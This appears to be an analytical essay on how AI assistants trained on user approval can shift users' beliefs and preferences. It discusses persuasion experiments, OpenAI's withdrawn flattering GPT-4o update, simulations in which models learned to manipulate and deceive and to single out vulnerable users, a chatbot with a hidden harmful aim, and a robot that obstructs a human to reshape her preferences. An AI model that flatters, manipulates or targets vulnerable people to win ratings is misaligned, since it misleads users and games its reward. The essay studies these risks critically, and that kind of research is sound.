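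The link between time spent with the chatbot and loneliness is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voices and topics but not the time, and lonely people may talk to the chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence on whether use grows with habit, because people averaged 5.32 minutes a day throughout, just above the minimum they had agreed to.

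An engineer can always include the entire conversation in the state, as in Carroll and colleagues' theorem about decision processes. The dynamics are then fixed by definition, but hardly any state occurs twice, so the system can't learn them by repetition. The playlist system could play the same song many times in a row and fit a curve to the ratings. An assistant couldn't usefully do this with a conversation, because the user's responses would mostly reflect annoyance at the repetition.

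Gârbacea proposes that assistants learn each user's preferences and update what they have learned as the user changes, for example from a beginner to an expert. Gârbacea sees the difficulty as distinguishing stable preferences from passing noise. This is the same problem as working out whether a listener needs a rest from a song or has permanently tired of it, except that the assistant's own replies may have caused the change. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, the locking in of a person's values and psychological manipulation among the risks of personalisation, but thinks developers can manage them by setting limits that apply to every user.

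### Working on the person who gives the rating

In the playlist, the system could affect a rating only by changing how much the listener enjoyed the song. An assistant can raise ratings in other ways. Suppose a user shows an assistant her business plan. Honest criticism would be worth 6 to her and praise would be worth 1, but on the spot she rates the criticism 4 and the praise 5. A system that learns from these ratings will choose praise. Her preferences haven't changed, since she still wants the business to succeed. The praise changed only her belief about how good the plan was, and therefore how good the reply was.

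A user's ratings still add up to a utility for whole conversations, but she would rank the conversations differently if she knew what each reply had done for her. This weakens the case for reading her approval as a fixed preference over conversations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after one text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade them. Control groups chatted about a neutral topic.

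Compared with the control group, ordinary people shifted others' opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. In a second experiment, debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. They shifted opinions by 9.7 points, 4.1 less than the AI. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed.

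Its advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was. Using a variety of arguments may therefore help, perhaps because one of them is likely to suit the listener, although the experiments can't distinguish this from other explanations. Accuracy mattered less, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people could hardly tell which persuaders made things up.

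These ratings mix beliefs with preferences. A person may support a policy more because she now thinks it will shorten hospital waiting times, which she always wanted, or because she has come to care more about waiting times. The importance of factual claims suggests much of the shift was in beliefs. An experimenter could test this by correcting the false claims afterwards. If support fell back to its old level, the person had been misinformed, and her ranking of outcomes need not have changed. If it stayed up, her preferences might have changed, or the true claims might have persuaded her.

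In one experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. A donation is closer to a revealed preference than a survey answer is, but it still depends on what the donor believes the money will do, and the AI was instructed to tell donors what the money would do.

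Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

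A single follow-up can't show how the effect faded. If it shrank by a constant share each month, as satiation does in the playlist, people kept about 83 percent of it from one month to the next. But they might equally have lost six sevenths of it in the first week and kept the rest. For someone who talks to an assistant every day, repeated small effects could build up in the first case and mostly vanish between conversations in the second. The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied, from 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the proposal to 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, so one rate of change would not fit everyone.

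Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI systems could persuade people when instructed to. They did not test whether training on approval would lead an assistant to persuade people without being told to. But they found that false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people's sense that they had learned a lot. Training an assistant to make users feel that they had learned something would therefore do little to favor true claims.

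In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not taken enough account of how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Tests with a small share of users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. Because users' ratings measured approval, a flattering model could pass these tests without anyone having changed their preferences or learned anything.

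This was the clickbait problem in an assistant, and researchers had begun studying it in simulations a year earlier. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of users simulated by other language models. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Additional safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

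Like the GPT-4o ratings, the simulated ratings measured approval. A conversation can't change a simulated user's preferences in the way it might change a person's, so the simulation is evidence about what training rewards. The experiments with people show what a capable model can do to opinions. The GPT-4o update confirmed that ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards flattery, but it did not show that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. An average rating would be a poor way to detect that, because if 98 users in 100 get honest replies, the average is almost the same however the model treats the other two.

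### A person who answers back

When a bandit picks songs, the listener can only rate them, but the user of an assistant can ask for reasons, correct mistakes, refuse advice and state what she wants. This gives her some protection against manipulation, especially if she knows the system's aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim. For some of them, the interface named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without this help.

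Much of the influence therefore depended on people not recognising it. If they had changed their minds for reasons they would have accepted with full information, the labels should have made less difference. But a warning can also make people distrust good advice. Both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated an honest one with the same labels. It measured beliefs over a single conversation. It also found 16 ways users responded or pushed back, none of which a bandit model could represent.

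A system that serves an active person without conversing with her can achieve its objective by limiting what she can do. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which a human and a robot make soup. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The human also gets a bonus of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0, so she comes to prefer whichever item she has been delivering.

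Suppose she starts at θ = 0 and likes only delivering plates. If the robot maximises real-time reward, it has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions, because someone who loves onions can earn up to 2 points more from each soup. If it maximises reward as judged by her initial preferences, it has an incentive to keep her from ever touching an onion, in case she starts to like them. One number that changes by a fixed rule completely summarises her past in this game, yet the robot interferes with her under either objective, though in a conversation she could at least tell it to stop.

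A conversational assistant can also collect the evidence that a reward log leaves out. It could tell a user how earlier users felt after watching an hour of videos every night for a week, ask whether she would prefer that week or one without videos, and ask again after she has had the week of videos.

Whoever asks the questions can influence the answers. Training on approval rewards an assistant for phrasing its questions so that the user endorses what it was already going to do, and after fifteen minutes of well-chosen facts she may sincerely agree. Her answers are more informative if she gives them before the assistant argues for a choice and if the system asking the questions is not rewarded based on them.

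Even an honest answer at the start can lead to reward lock-in, as it did for Bob, if the assistant treats it as final. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Engineers first learn his preferences, then train the chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them on his own.
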